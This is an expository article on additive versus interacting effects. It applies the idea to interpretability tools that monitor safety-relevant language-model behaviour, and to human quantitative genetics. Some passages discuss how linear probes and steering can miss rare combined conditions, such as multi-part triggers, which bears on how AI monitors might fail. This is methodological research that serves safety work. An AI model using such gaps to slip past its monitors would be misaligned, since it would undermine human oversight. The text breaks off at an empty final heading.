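# Additive Features and Interactions in Safety-Relevant Language Model Behavior

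## What it means for effects to add up or to interact

Language models sometimes refuse requests, deceive their users or write code with a security hole in it, and researchers can often find quantities inside the model that rise and fall with such behavior. How those quantities combine is a separate matter. Each may contribute a fixed amount of its own, so that the behavior is a plain sum of contributions. Or one of them may count only when another is present. Statisticians call the plain sum additive and any departure from it an interaction. Safety researchers have a practical stake in the difference, since many of the cheap tools for monitoring and correcting models work by adding things up. (Geneticists have a much older dispute of the same form, over epistasis, the interaction between genes at different places in the genome.)

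### Activations, features and the tools built on them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, a vector that often has several thousand entries. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer takes the activation as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

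A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the request concerning a weapon. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, and moving that point along the "French" direction should strengthen the French feature.

A linear probe is a detector that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries:

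s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here the z's are the entries and the w's are weights that researchers fit on labeled examples. A high score means that the property is probably present. Papers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds products of entries, such as z₁z₂, to the formula, so that one entry's effect on the score can depend on the value of another.

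Probes need labels, so they find only properties that someone thought to label. A feature dictionary is a set of directions, learned without labels, whose weighted sum approximately rebuilds an activation. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose training penalizes both error in the rebuilt activation and the number of directions used for each activation. The second penalty pushes each direction toward some recognizable property. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that one of the company's dictionaries resolved 13 million features.

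Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. It gives evidence about causes because it changes the activations, whereas a probe only reads them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions and combine them by adding the corresponding vectors. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) write this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept.

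In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction doesn't show that no others are. They recommend limiting each claim of linearity to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a strong form of the hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for transformers, but that single directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

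The best-known exception is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle, and do the same with the twelve months. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction can represent it. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles to compute sums that wrap around the week or the year. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, concentric shells for a token's position.

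It is unclear how much this weakens the hypothesis. In a note for Anthropic, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued that the hypothesis had combined two separate claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, so that features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense by scaling up. The circle of days contradicts only the first claim. Anyone who wants to detect Tuesdays can still look for the direction from the center of the circle toward Tuesday.

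Zhang and McCoy point out that a plain sum ignores order. If the vector for a sequence is just the sum of the vectors for its members, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same vector, and so do "the chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef". Their alternative first binds each item to its position by multiplying every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the position's vector, then adds the results. Content and position interact within each binding, and the bindings add up. On simple subject-verb-object sentences like these, approximations built this way captured over 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models, and over 90% in models designed to produce sentence embeddings.

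The hypothesis is about how features combine inside an activation. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to that activation, so effects on behavior may or may not add, whichever account of the vectors is right.

### Additive effects, interactions and the additive share

Take two factors, A and B, each present or absent, and an outcome such as the probability that a model refuses. A has an additive effect if adding A changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not B is there. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects fail to predict:

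(both) − (A only) − (B only) + (neither)

Three or more factors can also interact at once. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives a general test for interaction. A set of inputs does not interact if the function can be written as a sum of terms, each of which leaves out at least one input in the set.

To say how large the interactions are, statisticians break the outcome into a series of terms:

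f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + higher terms

The first term is the mean. The single-factor terms give the average effect of each factor, the pairwise terms give what pairs add beyond that, and higher-order terms continue the pattern. Without a further rule, the split is not unique, since one can move an amount from a pairwise term into a single-factor term and leave every prediction unchanged. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, make it unique with a decades-old convention in which simpler terms account for as much of the variance as they can and interactions account only for the rest.

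Lengerich and colleagues show that, under this convention, "both present" and "at least one present" are more alike than they look. When each factor is present half the time, the two rules have the same single-factor terms, and their interactions differ only in sign. The interaction has the shape of "exactly one present". According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), the product of two factors is a pure interaction only if the factors are uncorrelated and each averages zero. Otherwise, the single-factor terms absorb some of it.

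If the factors vary independently, the variances of the terms sum to the variance of the outcome. The additive share is the fraction of that variance explained by the single-factor terms, which is the most any additive model can explain. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use the remaining fraction for features from a dictionary, and it is small in many of their settings.

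### The same rule at different frequencies

Suppose that a message concerns explosives with probability p and, independently, asks for instructions with probability p. The outcome is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p² and its variance is p²(1 − p²). Now consider the topic alone. If the message does not concern explosives, the outcome is certainly 0; if it does, the expected outcome is p. A factor that is present with probability p and shifts the expectation by p contributes a variance of p² × p(1 − p). There are two such factors. Dividing their joint contribution, 2p³(1 − p), by the total gives

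additive share of "both present" = 2p / (1 + p)

For "exactly one present", a natural example is the truth of a sentence that may contain the word "not". "Paris is in France" is true and so is "Paris is not in Italy": the sentence is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, that the underlying claim is true or that the sentence negates it. A factor now moves the expected outcome from p to 1 − p, a shift of 1 − 2p. The interaction, by the four-term formula above, is −2. The same bookkeeping gives

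additive share of "exactly one present" = (1 − 2p)² / [(1 − 2p)² + 2p(1 − p)]

| How often each factor is present | Additive share, "both present" | Additive share, "exactly one present" |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The rows use the same rules and differ only in how often the factors occur. As that frequency changes, one rule goes from mostly additive to an almost pure interaction, and the other goes from a pure interaction to almost additive.

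A theorem by Ma and colleagues explains why. Under independent sampling, a term that involves k factors contributes the square of its average effect times [p(1 − p)]ᵏ. For a pair, the weight is 1/16 at p = 0.5 and about 1/10,000 at p = 0.01. Under the "exactly one" rule, rare factors almost never occur together, so their interaction, though large, rarely affects the outcome. Under the "both" rule, they occur together just as rarely, but the outcome is 0 unless they do. At p = 0.01, the best additive model of this rule predicts an outcome of 0.02 for a message that meets both conditions, but the true value is 1.

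An additive share depends on both the rule and the sampling distribution, so a share measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Researchers often build test sets in which each property appears about half the time, whereas dangerous properties are presumably rare in ordinary traffic. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. For the "both present" rule, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the additive share from two thirds to almost zero.

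### The unit of measurement

Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Models usually turn internal scores into probabilities at the last step. For a yes-or-no outcome, the scale that matches those scores is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of −4 to a probability of 0.018.

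Suppose the log-odds of a behavior are −4 at baseline, and each of two factors adds exactly 2. The log-odds are then −2 with either factor alone and 0 with both, so there is no interaction on this scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018 at baseline, 0.119 with either factor alone and 0.50 with both. Each factor alone raises the probability by 0.101, so adding the two changes to the baseline predicts 0.22, which is less than half the true figure. The same four observations therefore show a strong interaction when measured as probabilities and none when measured as log-odds.

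In a still simpler example from Lengerich and colleagues, the product of two positive quantities contains an interaction, but its logarithm does not, because it is the sum of their logarithms. But rescaling cannot remove every interaction. Under the "exactly one" rule, each factor raises the outcome when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, and no rescaling that preserves the order of outcomes can make those two effects equal.

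The log-odds example also shows that the phrase "additive model" is ambiguous. The prediction of 0.22 came from measuring each factor's effect alone, against the baseline, and adding both effects to the baseline. An additive model fitted to all four cases, with each equally common, does much better. It predicts 0.43 for the pair and explains about 86% of the variance in probability, but it also predicts an impossible probability of −0.05 when neither factor is present.

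The two procedures can give very different results. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) disturbed ten components of DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA, in various combinations and tried to predict the effect on the model's error. Summing the separately measured effects gave an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of −0.02, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The fitted additive model reached 0.52 on held-out combinations, and a model with pairwise terms reached 0.89. A paper that reports "additivity" might mean that it summed separate effects or that it fitted an additive model.

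### Three questions that come apart

Discussions of whether a behavior is "linear" in a language model tend to run together three questions:

1. **Detection.** Can a weighted sum of the activation's entries tell when the behavior is present?
2. **Intervention.** If one changes several features at once, is the effect on behavior the sum of the effects of changing each?
3. **Origin.** Does the behavior arise from a combination of earlier conditions? Some models, for example, have a trigger, an input condition that switches on a behavior the model otherwise does not show, and a trigger may itself have several parts.

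An answer to one does not supply the others. Detection does not even follow the additive share. At p = 0.01 the "both present" rule has an additive share of 0.02, yet a weighted sum detects it perfectly: count the factors and raise the alarm at two. "Exactly one present" has a share of 0.98 at the same frequency, and no weighted sum of the two factors with a threshold gets all four cases right, because any weights that put each factor alone above the threshold put the pair above it as well. (The mistake is cheap here. A detector that fires at one or more errs only on the pair, about once in 10,000 messages.)

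Detecting information in a model also does not show what the model does with it. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which a probe can test, from whether it uses that representation to produce its output, which takes an intervention to test. Probes sometimes detect combinations that the model has no evident use for. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns probes that detect "exactly one of" two unrelated properties in Llama 2 13B, such as whether a statement begins with the name Alice and whether it contains the word "not". One commenter tried something similar on another model and got over 90% accuracy on each property but at most 75% on the combination, which a probe can also reach by detecting "at least one" instead. Another suggested that a model might never compute the combination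 itself. If it computes each property slightly differently when the other is present, a probe can detect that difference.

Ma and colleagues prove that the effects of removing features from an activation add exactly if, over the range of activations tested, the measured behavior is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Any interaction found in an experiment that removes features this way therefore comes from nonlinear steps after the point of intervention. The experiment does not detect interactions in earlier layers, because their results are already in the activation.

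This is also why the answers can differ from layer to layer. For example, a common type of hidden unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is x₁ + x₂ − 1, where each x is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if not, the unit outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If a second unit receives x₁ + x₂, subtracting twice the first unit's output from the second's gives 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. Tsang and colleagues show that inputs to a simple feedforward network can interact only if they meet at a shared nonlinear unit, because paths that don't meet before the output are only summed there.

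Once the unit has fired, the layer multiplies the unit's output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, where the combination is a direction like any other. A probe on an earlier layer may need a product term to detect "exactly one present", while a probe on a later layer detects it with plain weights. Interventions also differ before and after the unit. For "both present", deleting either condition before the unit lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, so the separate effects sum to −2, but deleting both lowers the outcome by only 1. After the unit, an intervention deletes a single direction, and the direction itself doesn't show that it came from two conditions.

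OthelloGPT illustrates all of these points. It is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs, from lists of moves alone. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared probes for the state of each square. Linear probes for black, white or empty reached only about 75% accuracy, while nonlinear probes reached 98%, and earlier researchers had concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99% by the fourth layer.

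A disc belongs to the player about to move when exactly one of two conditions holds: the disc is black, or it is white's turn. Each condition is true roughly half the time, so the additive share in terms of color and turn is close to zero, yet the model stores the combination as a direction. If ownership is treated as the basic feature instead, color depends on the interaction between ownership and turn, and a linear probe for color fails, as expected.

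Nanda and colleagues also steered the model by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square, then checked the predicted moves against the altered board. Errors averaged 2.7 per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it, so the model uses the direction. But the effects of several such changes cannot simply add. In Othello a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so whether flipping one disc makes a move legal depends on the discs beside it.

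## Human traits: why additive models fit and what that does not show

Genes interact constantly, both by regulating one another and through the proteins they encode, which form complexes and work in chains of reactions. Yet when geneticists model a trait such as height by adding up small contributions from each gene variant, the sum usually accounts for most of the variation traceable to genes. Geneticists have long disagreed about what this shows. Their disagreement matters for language models too, because a weighted sum of features can fit a language model's behavior well for reasons that have little to do with how the model produces it.

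### Splitting the genetic variance

A locus is a place in the genome, and an allele is a version of the DNA that can occur there. Humans carry two copies of most loci, so if a locus has two alleles, C and c, a person is CC, Cc or cc. The allele frequency of C, written p, is the fraction of all copies in the population that are C.

Let the three genotypes have average trait values of +a (for CC), d (for Cc) and −a (for cc). If d = 0, each copy of C adds the same amount. If d = a, one copy has the full effect of two, and C is dominant while c is recessive. Dominance is an interaction between the two alleles at one locus, whereas epistasis is an interaction between loci. Geneticists split the variance accordingly:

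genetic variance = additive variance + dominance variance + epistatic variance

Additive variance is the most genetic variance that a weighted sum of allele counts can explain. The rest is dominance variance, which comes from interactions between alleles at the same locus, and epistatic variance, which comes from interactions between loci. Additive variance divided by total genetic variance is therefore an additive share, with the population as the sampling distribution. This approach builds on work from 1918, when the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many loci of small effect, each obeying Mendel's rules, could produce a continuous trait such as height.

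Even at a single locus, the additive share can differ greatly from what one would guess from the biology. For a completely dominant allele it is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the frequency of the recessive allele. This is the same formula as for "both present", because the recessive form of the trait appears only when both copies are c. A gene that works the same way in two populations can therefore have an additive share of 0.95 where the dominant allele is rare (q = 0.9) and 0.18 where it is common (q = 0.1).

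### Why interacting genes look additive

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, reviewed evidence from animals and human twins. Identical twins share all genetic effects. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance on average, but only a quarter of the dominance variance and at most a quarter of the epistatic variance. So if additive effects alone make twins alike, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Dominance and epistasis raise this ratio, and a shared environment lowers it.

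Hill and colleagues collected results for 86 traits from one Australian research group, each measured in more than 100 twin pairs of each kind. The average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins, twice the 0.29 for fraternal twins. For the 42 traits that came from clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and height, the averages were 0.67 and 0.35.

These figures fit a purely additive account but don't require one. The same 0.58 and 0.29 would result if additive effects made up 28% of the variance, pairwise interactions 20% and shared environment 10%. Hill and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that interactions and shared environment would cancel out in this way. Their evidence from animals does not rely on twins. For the number of bristles on a fruit fly, about 80% of the genetic variance is additive, even though detailed genetic experiments have found substantial epistasis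 for the same trait.

To explain how both can be true, they worked out what happens with two loci, B and C, that interact as strongly as possible. BBCC and bbcc individuals have a trait value of 2a, BBcc and bbCC individuals have 0, and everyone else has a. In a BB individual, each copy of C adds a. In a bb individual, each copy subtracts a, and in a Bb individual it does nothing. The additive share is

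1 − H₁H₂ / (H₁ + H₂ − 3H₁H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the fractions of the population with two different alleles at the first and second locus. With random mating, H = 2p(1 − p). If both loci have the same allele frequency, the additive share is 0.88 at p = 0.1, 0.69 at 0.2, 0.43 at 0.3, 0.14 at 0.4 and 0 at 0.5.

When B has a frequency of 0.1, 81% of the population is bb and only 1% is BB. A copy of C therefore lowers the trait in most individuals, and its average effect is −0.8a, which a weighted sum can easily capture. When B has a frequency of 0.5, C raises the trait in a quarter of the population and lowers it by the same amount in another quarter, so its average effect is zero even though it affects half the population.

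The additive share expected in nature then depends on which allele frequencies are typical. When chance alone decides whether new mutations spread, most alleles are either rare or nearly universal. If the allele that raises the trait is as likely to be the new one as the old one, its frequency p follows a U-shaped distribution proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. Hill and colleagues computed the expected additive share under this distribution for several kinds of gene action, and compared it with the shares expected when allele frequencies are all one half and when they are uniformly distributed.

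| Gene action | All frequencies 0.5 | Uniform | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dominance, one locus | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two loci, B reverses the effect of C | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Duplicate genes, 2 loci | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Duplicate genes, 100 loci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They also analyzed three published gene pairs chosen for their extreme epistasis. The additive shares were 0.05, 0.11 and 0 at allele frequencies of one half, but 0.78, 0.85 and 0.42 under the U-shaped curve.

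The duplicate-gene model in the bottom row of the table is a counterexample. The trait has its normal value unless an individual has two recessive alleles at every locus, so any single working copy is enough. With 100 loci, each one matters only in individuals who lack a working copy at the other 99. Such individuals are so rare under all three frequency distributions in the table that each locus has almost no average effect, and almost all the genetic variance is epistatic. (It would be mostly additive only if working copies were very rare at every locus.) Hill and colleagues reject this as a model of real traits because it cannot account for the resemblance of siblings or the steady response of animals to selective breeding. Their argument relies on these observations, because the mathematics alone does not rule out systems of many interacting parts in which an additive model explains almost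 nothing.

Comparing populations with different allele frequencies would test the theory directly, but the evidence is limited. In maize, the additive share averaged 0.57 in ordinary outbred populations and 0.50 in crosses where every allele frequency was one half. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Hill and colleagues called the data inconclusive.

Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, object that natural selection changes allele frequencies. They simulated 56 rules for turning the genotype at two loci into a trait value, 51 of them epistatic, and assumed that the trait directly affected reproductive success. Selection soon eliminated the variation at purely additive loci. Many of the epistatic rules kept both alleles in the population for a long time, often at intermediate frequencies, and most of the remaining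 genetic variance was non-additive. This is a serious problem for the theory as applied to fertility or survival, but less so for traits under weak selection. Hill and colleagues had also modeled harmful recessive mutations, for which the additive share of genetic variance was 0.44, their lowest figure under selection, but these mutations contributed little variance of any kind.

### The term that comes first

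In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) accept that additive variance is usually large. But they argue that it would be large almost regardless of how the genes act, because of the order in which geneticists fit the terms.

At a single locus, geneticists code each person as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of C, and fit a straight line to the trait values by least squares, the standard method. The additive variance is the variance of the fitted values, and the dominance variance is the variance of what is left over. Least squares finds the line that explains the most variance, so the additive variance includes everything a straight line can explain, even variance that exists only because C is dominant. When there are several loci, the epistatic variance is only what remains after the additive and dominance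 terms have been fitted.

The algebra does not require this order. Huang and Mackay recoded the three genotypes as 0, 2 and 2, which assumes that C is dominant, and fitted that term first. This dominance term explains all the variance if C is dominant, but it also explains most of the variance if the locus is perfectly additive, unless C is common. Allele counts explain a fraction 2q/(1 + q) of the variance at a dominant locus, and the dominant coding explains the same fraction at an additive one, because in both cases the fraction is the squared correlation between the two codings.

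They did the same for epistasis. Each locus gets a score of −1, 0 or 1, and the interaction term is the product of two scores. This term also explains most of the variance of a purely additive trait under most circumstances. If B is rare, almost everyone is bb and scores −1 at that locus, so the interaction term is nearly the same variable as the additive score for C with its sign reversed.

Huang and Mackay also simulated traits with 1,000 loci in 5,000 people, using the U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies. The true gene action was additive, dominant or epistatic, and they analyzed each trait with all three codings. Every coding captured a large part of the genetic variance, almost always more than 40%, whatever the true gene action. Among codings that did not match the gene action, the additive one did best, probably because it only counts alleles, while the others require knowing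 which allele is dominant or which loci interact.

Finally, Huang and Mackay analyzed the heights of 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry. They assumed that the rarer allele was always recessive, and for the interaction coding they paired variants at random. These assumptions are surely wrong for most variants, yet both codings explained a substantial fraction of the variance in height, with higher point estimates than the additive coding. If a large additive variance implied that epistasis is unimportant, this result would imply that additive effects are unimportant. Huang and Mackay reject both inferences, and they do not recommend their own codings for practical use.

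Their argument is compatible with the theory of Hill and colleagues, which assumes that genes interact and explains why the variance looks additive anyway. But it rules out inferring how genes act from the variance. Huang and Mackay quote a standard textbook's warning that additive variance "is not an indication that any of the genes act additively". The same caution applies to language models. An additive model may explain 90% of the variance in some behavior whether or not the features interact, and an interaction model fitted first might explain nearly as much.

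Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, studied 11 pairs of loci that affect the flowers of the yellow monkeyflower. For each pair, they bred plants with all nine combinations of genotypes on an otherwise uniform genetic background. Interactions were abundant, yet the measured effects implied that most of the genetic variance in a population would be additive. The average effect of an allele also depended heavily on the alleles at other loci, so interactions helped determine the additive variance itself, and a shift in allele frequencies elsewhere in the genome would change it. Hill and colleagues similarly concluded that, in medicine, if epistasis is real, a variant with a clear effect in one population may have little effect in another.

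### Predicting a population and intervening on an individual

None of this makes additive variance useless. Parents pass on one allele from each locus, and the shuffling of loci between generations breaks up most combinations. What offspring reliably inherit is the average effect of each allele. Breeders summarize this as

response to selection = narrow-sense heritability × selection differential

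Narrow-sense heritability is the additive variance divided by the total variance of the trait, including the part due to the environment. The selection differential is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the population average. If the selection differential is 10 centimeters and the narrow-sense heritability is 0.4, the offspring will average about 4 centimeters above the population average. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the average effects come from genes that act alone or from genes that interact. Huang and Mackay agree, and recommend keeping additive variance for predicting the resemblance between relatives and the short-term response to selection.

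The prediction is about the average of many offspring over a generation or so. Changing one individual is a different problem. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, explores it with simulations in The Infinitesimal's *Beneath the surface of the sum*. The simplest of them has a trait equal to the product of the allele counts at two loci. The best additive model captures 80% of the resulting variance when both alleles have a frequency of 50%, but only 17% when both have a frequency of 5%. (Both figures follow from the formula 4p/(1 + 3p).)

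This is consistent with Hill and colleagues' finding that rare alleles made the variance more additive, because the two models involve different interactions. The product model behaves like "both present", while their two-locus model behaves like "exactly one present", so a rare B reverses the effect of C in only a few individuals.

A mostly additive result for the product rule therefore depends on including common alleles. For example, suppose two pairs of loci have the same effect size, with both alleles at 5% in the first pair and at 95% in the second. The second pair contributes about 64 times as much variance, nearly all of it additive, so the additive share for the two pairs together is 97%. Hill and colleagues note that their general conclusion depends on this kind of symmetry. If selection keeps the relevant alleles rare, only the first pair remains and the additive share is 17%.

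Gusev found the same dependence for traits with many variants that acted only through pairwise products. An additive model recovered more than 80% of the genetic variance when the variants covered the full range of frequencies, but less than half when all the alleles had frequencies below 20%.

He then simulated an intervention that disabled variants one step at a time to bring every individual below the population average on a trait such as cholesterol. One strategy disabled whichever of the individual's variants had the largest positive average effect. The other disabled the pair with the largest positive interaction. When the interacting alleles were rare, the first strategy often raised the trait further, even though it removed variants associated with higher trait values. Some individuals ran out of variants to disable while still well above the target. The second strategy steadily lowered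 the trait in everyone. When the variants covered the full range of frequencies, both strategies generally worked.

An allele that is "bad" on average can protect some of the people who carry it. Suppose that allele A raises a harmful trait by 3 units in people who carry B and lowers it by 2 units in people who carry C, and that B and C are equally common. Across the population, A is associated with a higher trait value, and an additive model correctly gives it a positive weight. But in someone who carries C and not B, removing A raises the trait by 2 units. Similarly, researchers who steer a language model by removing the feature with the largest average effect risk increasing the behavior they want to reduce on any particular prompt.

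Explained variance can also understate what an intervention can do. In *The mystery of missing heritability* (2012), Zuk, Hechter and colleagues give the example of the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme involved in making cholesterol. The gene explains a tiny fraction of the variation in cholesterol levels, yet it is a powerful target for cholesterol-lowering drugs. The variation it explains depends on how much the gene differs between people, and a drug can change the enzyme's activity by much more than those differences do.

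### Direct searches for interactions

How realistic these risks are for human traits depends on how common strong interactions are. Geneticists have searched for them by testing whether the effect of one variant changes with another, and have found few. The largest search that The Infinitesimal lists covered about 1,000 common variants associated with height in some 3.6 million customers of the testing company 23andMe, and found no significant interaction among the roughly half a million pairs. The sample was large enough to detect an interaction of about 2.4 millimeters even when one of the alleles had a frequency of only 1%.

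This is strong evidence about those variants, but the researchers selected them because each has a detectable average effect. A pair like B and C at frequencies of one half, whose separate effects average out to zero, would not have been selected.

Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) test whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome taken together, rather than testing pairs of variants one by one. An earlier version of the work used data from the UK Biobank, a database of about half a million volunteers, and found less than one significant variant per trait by Gusev's count. An older paper that reported many interactions affecting gene activity was retracted. The apparent interactions were largely artifacts of inflated test statistics and of markers that tracked the causal variants imperfectly.

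Other studies have combined rare variants of large effect with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common variants. Gusev reports that common variants still matter in people with a gene defect that seriously disrupts development. In work by Kingdom and colleagues (2024), carriers of rare variants in genes linked to developmental delay scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on a test of reasoning. But the two effects added up, and carriers with a polygenic score for education above the 70th percentile matched the general average on the test.

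Fahed and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for breast cancer. Each standard deviation of the polygenic score multiplied the odds of disease by 1.44 in carriers of rare high-risk variants and by 1.57 in everyone else, a difference well within the margin of error. The effects of the score and the variants add on the log-odds scale, but the same difference in score changes the probability of disease more for carriers, whose risk is higher to begin with.

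A polygenic score can also miss interactions. If a rare variant strengthens the effects of some common variants and weakens those of others, the changes can cancel in the total, and the score will appear to work equally well in carriers and non-carriers. Sheppard et al. (2021), in *A model and test for coordinated polygenic epistasis in complex traits*, look for interactions that follow a shared pattern across many variants, which would not cancel in this way.

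Imperfect markers create another bias toward additivity. Studies often measure a marker near the causal variant instead of the variant itself. If the squared correlation between marker and variant is 0.8, the marker captures 80% of the additive variance. Detecting an interaction between two such variants relies on two imperfect markers, which together capture only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the interaction variance. Hemani and colleagues showed that as markers get worse, some epistatic patterns look entirely additive and others disappear.

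Attempts to estimate the hidden interaction variance have been questioned. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* presents a method for doing this from the results of ordinary additive scans. A reviewer of an early version objected that its estimates of additive heritability were biased, and that there was no good evidence for the widespread interactions between neighboring variants that the method assumed.

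Cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that restricts its ability to pump blood, is one human exception to additivity. Researchers long attributed the inherited form to single mutations, but Stanford Medicine (2026) reports that a team there has identified interactions among several genes as a key driver, and has since found three more gene pairs that contribute. Strong interactions therefore occur in human disease, but cases like this don't show that they explain much of the variation in ordinary traits. On present evidence, most common variants behave additively.

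### The limiting-pathway model

Zuk and colleagues proposed a model in which interactions are large but standard methods would miss them. They were trying to explain "missing heritability", the gap between the variance that twin studies attributed to genes and the much smaller amount accounted for by the variants geneticists had identified. They suggested that the twin estimates might be too high, whereas the usual explanation was that many variants remained to be found.

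In their model, a trait depends on several biological pathways, each of which is itself a perfectly additive trait. The trait equals the lowest pathway value, much as the scarcest part limits an assembly line's output. The variants within a pathway add up, but taking the minimum makes every variant in one pathway interact with every variant in the others.

Twin studies usually estimate heritability as twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. This formula counts additive variance once but pairwise interaction variance one and a half times. Zuk and colleagues worked through an example with four pathways, each 50% heritable, in which siblings share half of the environmental variance. The twin correlations are 0.624 and 0.354, so the estimated heritability is 54.0%, while the true narrow-sense heritability is 25.4%. A geneticist who had found every relevant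 variant would conclude that more than half of the heritability was missing. Zuk and colleagues call this nonexistent part phantom heritability.

For Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, geneticists had found 71 loci that explained 21.5% of the estimated heritability. If the disease follows a three-pathway model, 62.8% of that estimate is phantom, and the same loci explain 57.5% of the true additive heritability. The family data were compatible with both this model and an additive one. The three-pathway model's twin correlations also fall well within the range that Hill and colleagues reported for their 86 traits, so they are not evidence against it.

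A search for interactions may also miss them. In a three-pathway disease model, Zuk and colleagues considered two variants in different pathways, each with a frequency of 20% and each raising the risk 1.3-fold. Detecting the variants takes a sample of about 4,900 people, while detecting the interaction between them takes about 450,000. For years, therefore, failing to find interactions was only weak evidence that they were absent. The height search had eight times as many participants, so its negative result is harder to dismiss, but the common variants it tested have small effects, averaging less than 2 millimeters each.

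Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013), in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*, replied that the model requires a large shared-environment effect when a trait is highly heritable. They used height as an example, with correlations of 0.89 for identical twins and 0.47 for fraternal twins. Four pathways would make 61% of the estimated heritability phantom, but only if the shared family environment accounted for 39% of the variation in height. With ten pathways, it would have to account for 61%. The objection has little force for a weakly heritable trait such as high-fat dairy consumption, where ten pathways give 56% phantom heritability with a shared environment of only 10%.

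They also questioned the assumption that the pathways are independent, since many genes take part in several pathways. If the correlation between pathways is 0.2, the phantom share for height with four pathways falls from 61% to 43%. Biochemists have also largely abandoned the idea that a single step limits a chain of reactions, because control is usually spread over many enzymes.

Whether the shared environment has a large effect is still unsettled. Stringer and colleagues argue that a large effect would make siblings who grow up apart much less alike than siblings who grow up together, and that adoption studies tend to support the twin estimates. Gusev, by contrast, argues that estimates from twins, families and adoptees disagree. Possible reasons include limiting pathways, interactions confined to rare variants, and ordinary environmental bias in the twin studies. Zuk and colleagues offered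 the limiting-pathway model only to prove that large hidden interactions are possible.

If it does describe some traits, a treatment for one of them could have a worthwhile average effect and still fail most of the people who receive it. Suppose that depression depends on whichever of several brain pathways is functioning worst. Improving any other pathway would then do nothing for the patient, however strongly that pathway is associated with depression in the population.

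Stringer and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes several distinct diseases that doctors have grouped under one name. Each disease might have purely additive causes, and the interaction would come from the diagnosis, which applies to anyone with at least one of the diseases. A label such as "deceptive" could have the same effect in research on language models if it covers several behaviors with separate causes.

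## Yeast crosses: interactions measured directly

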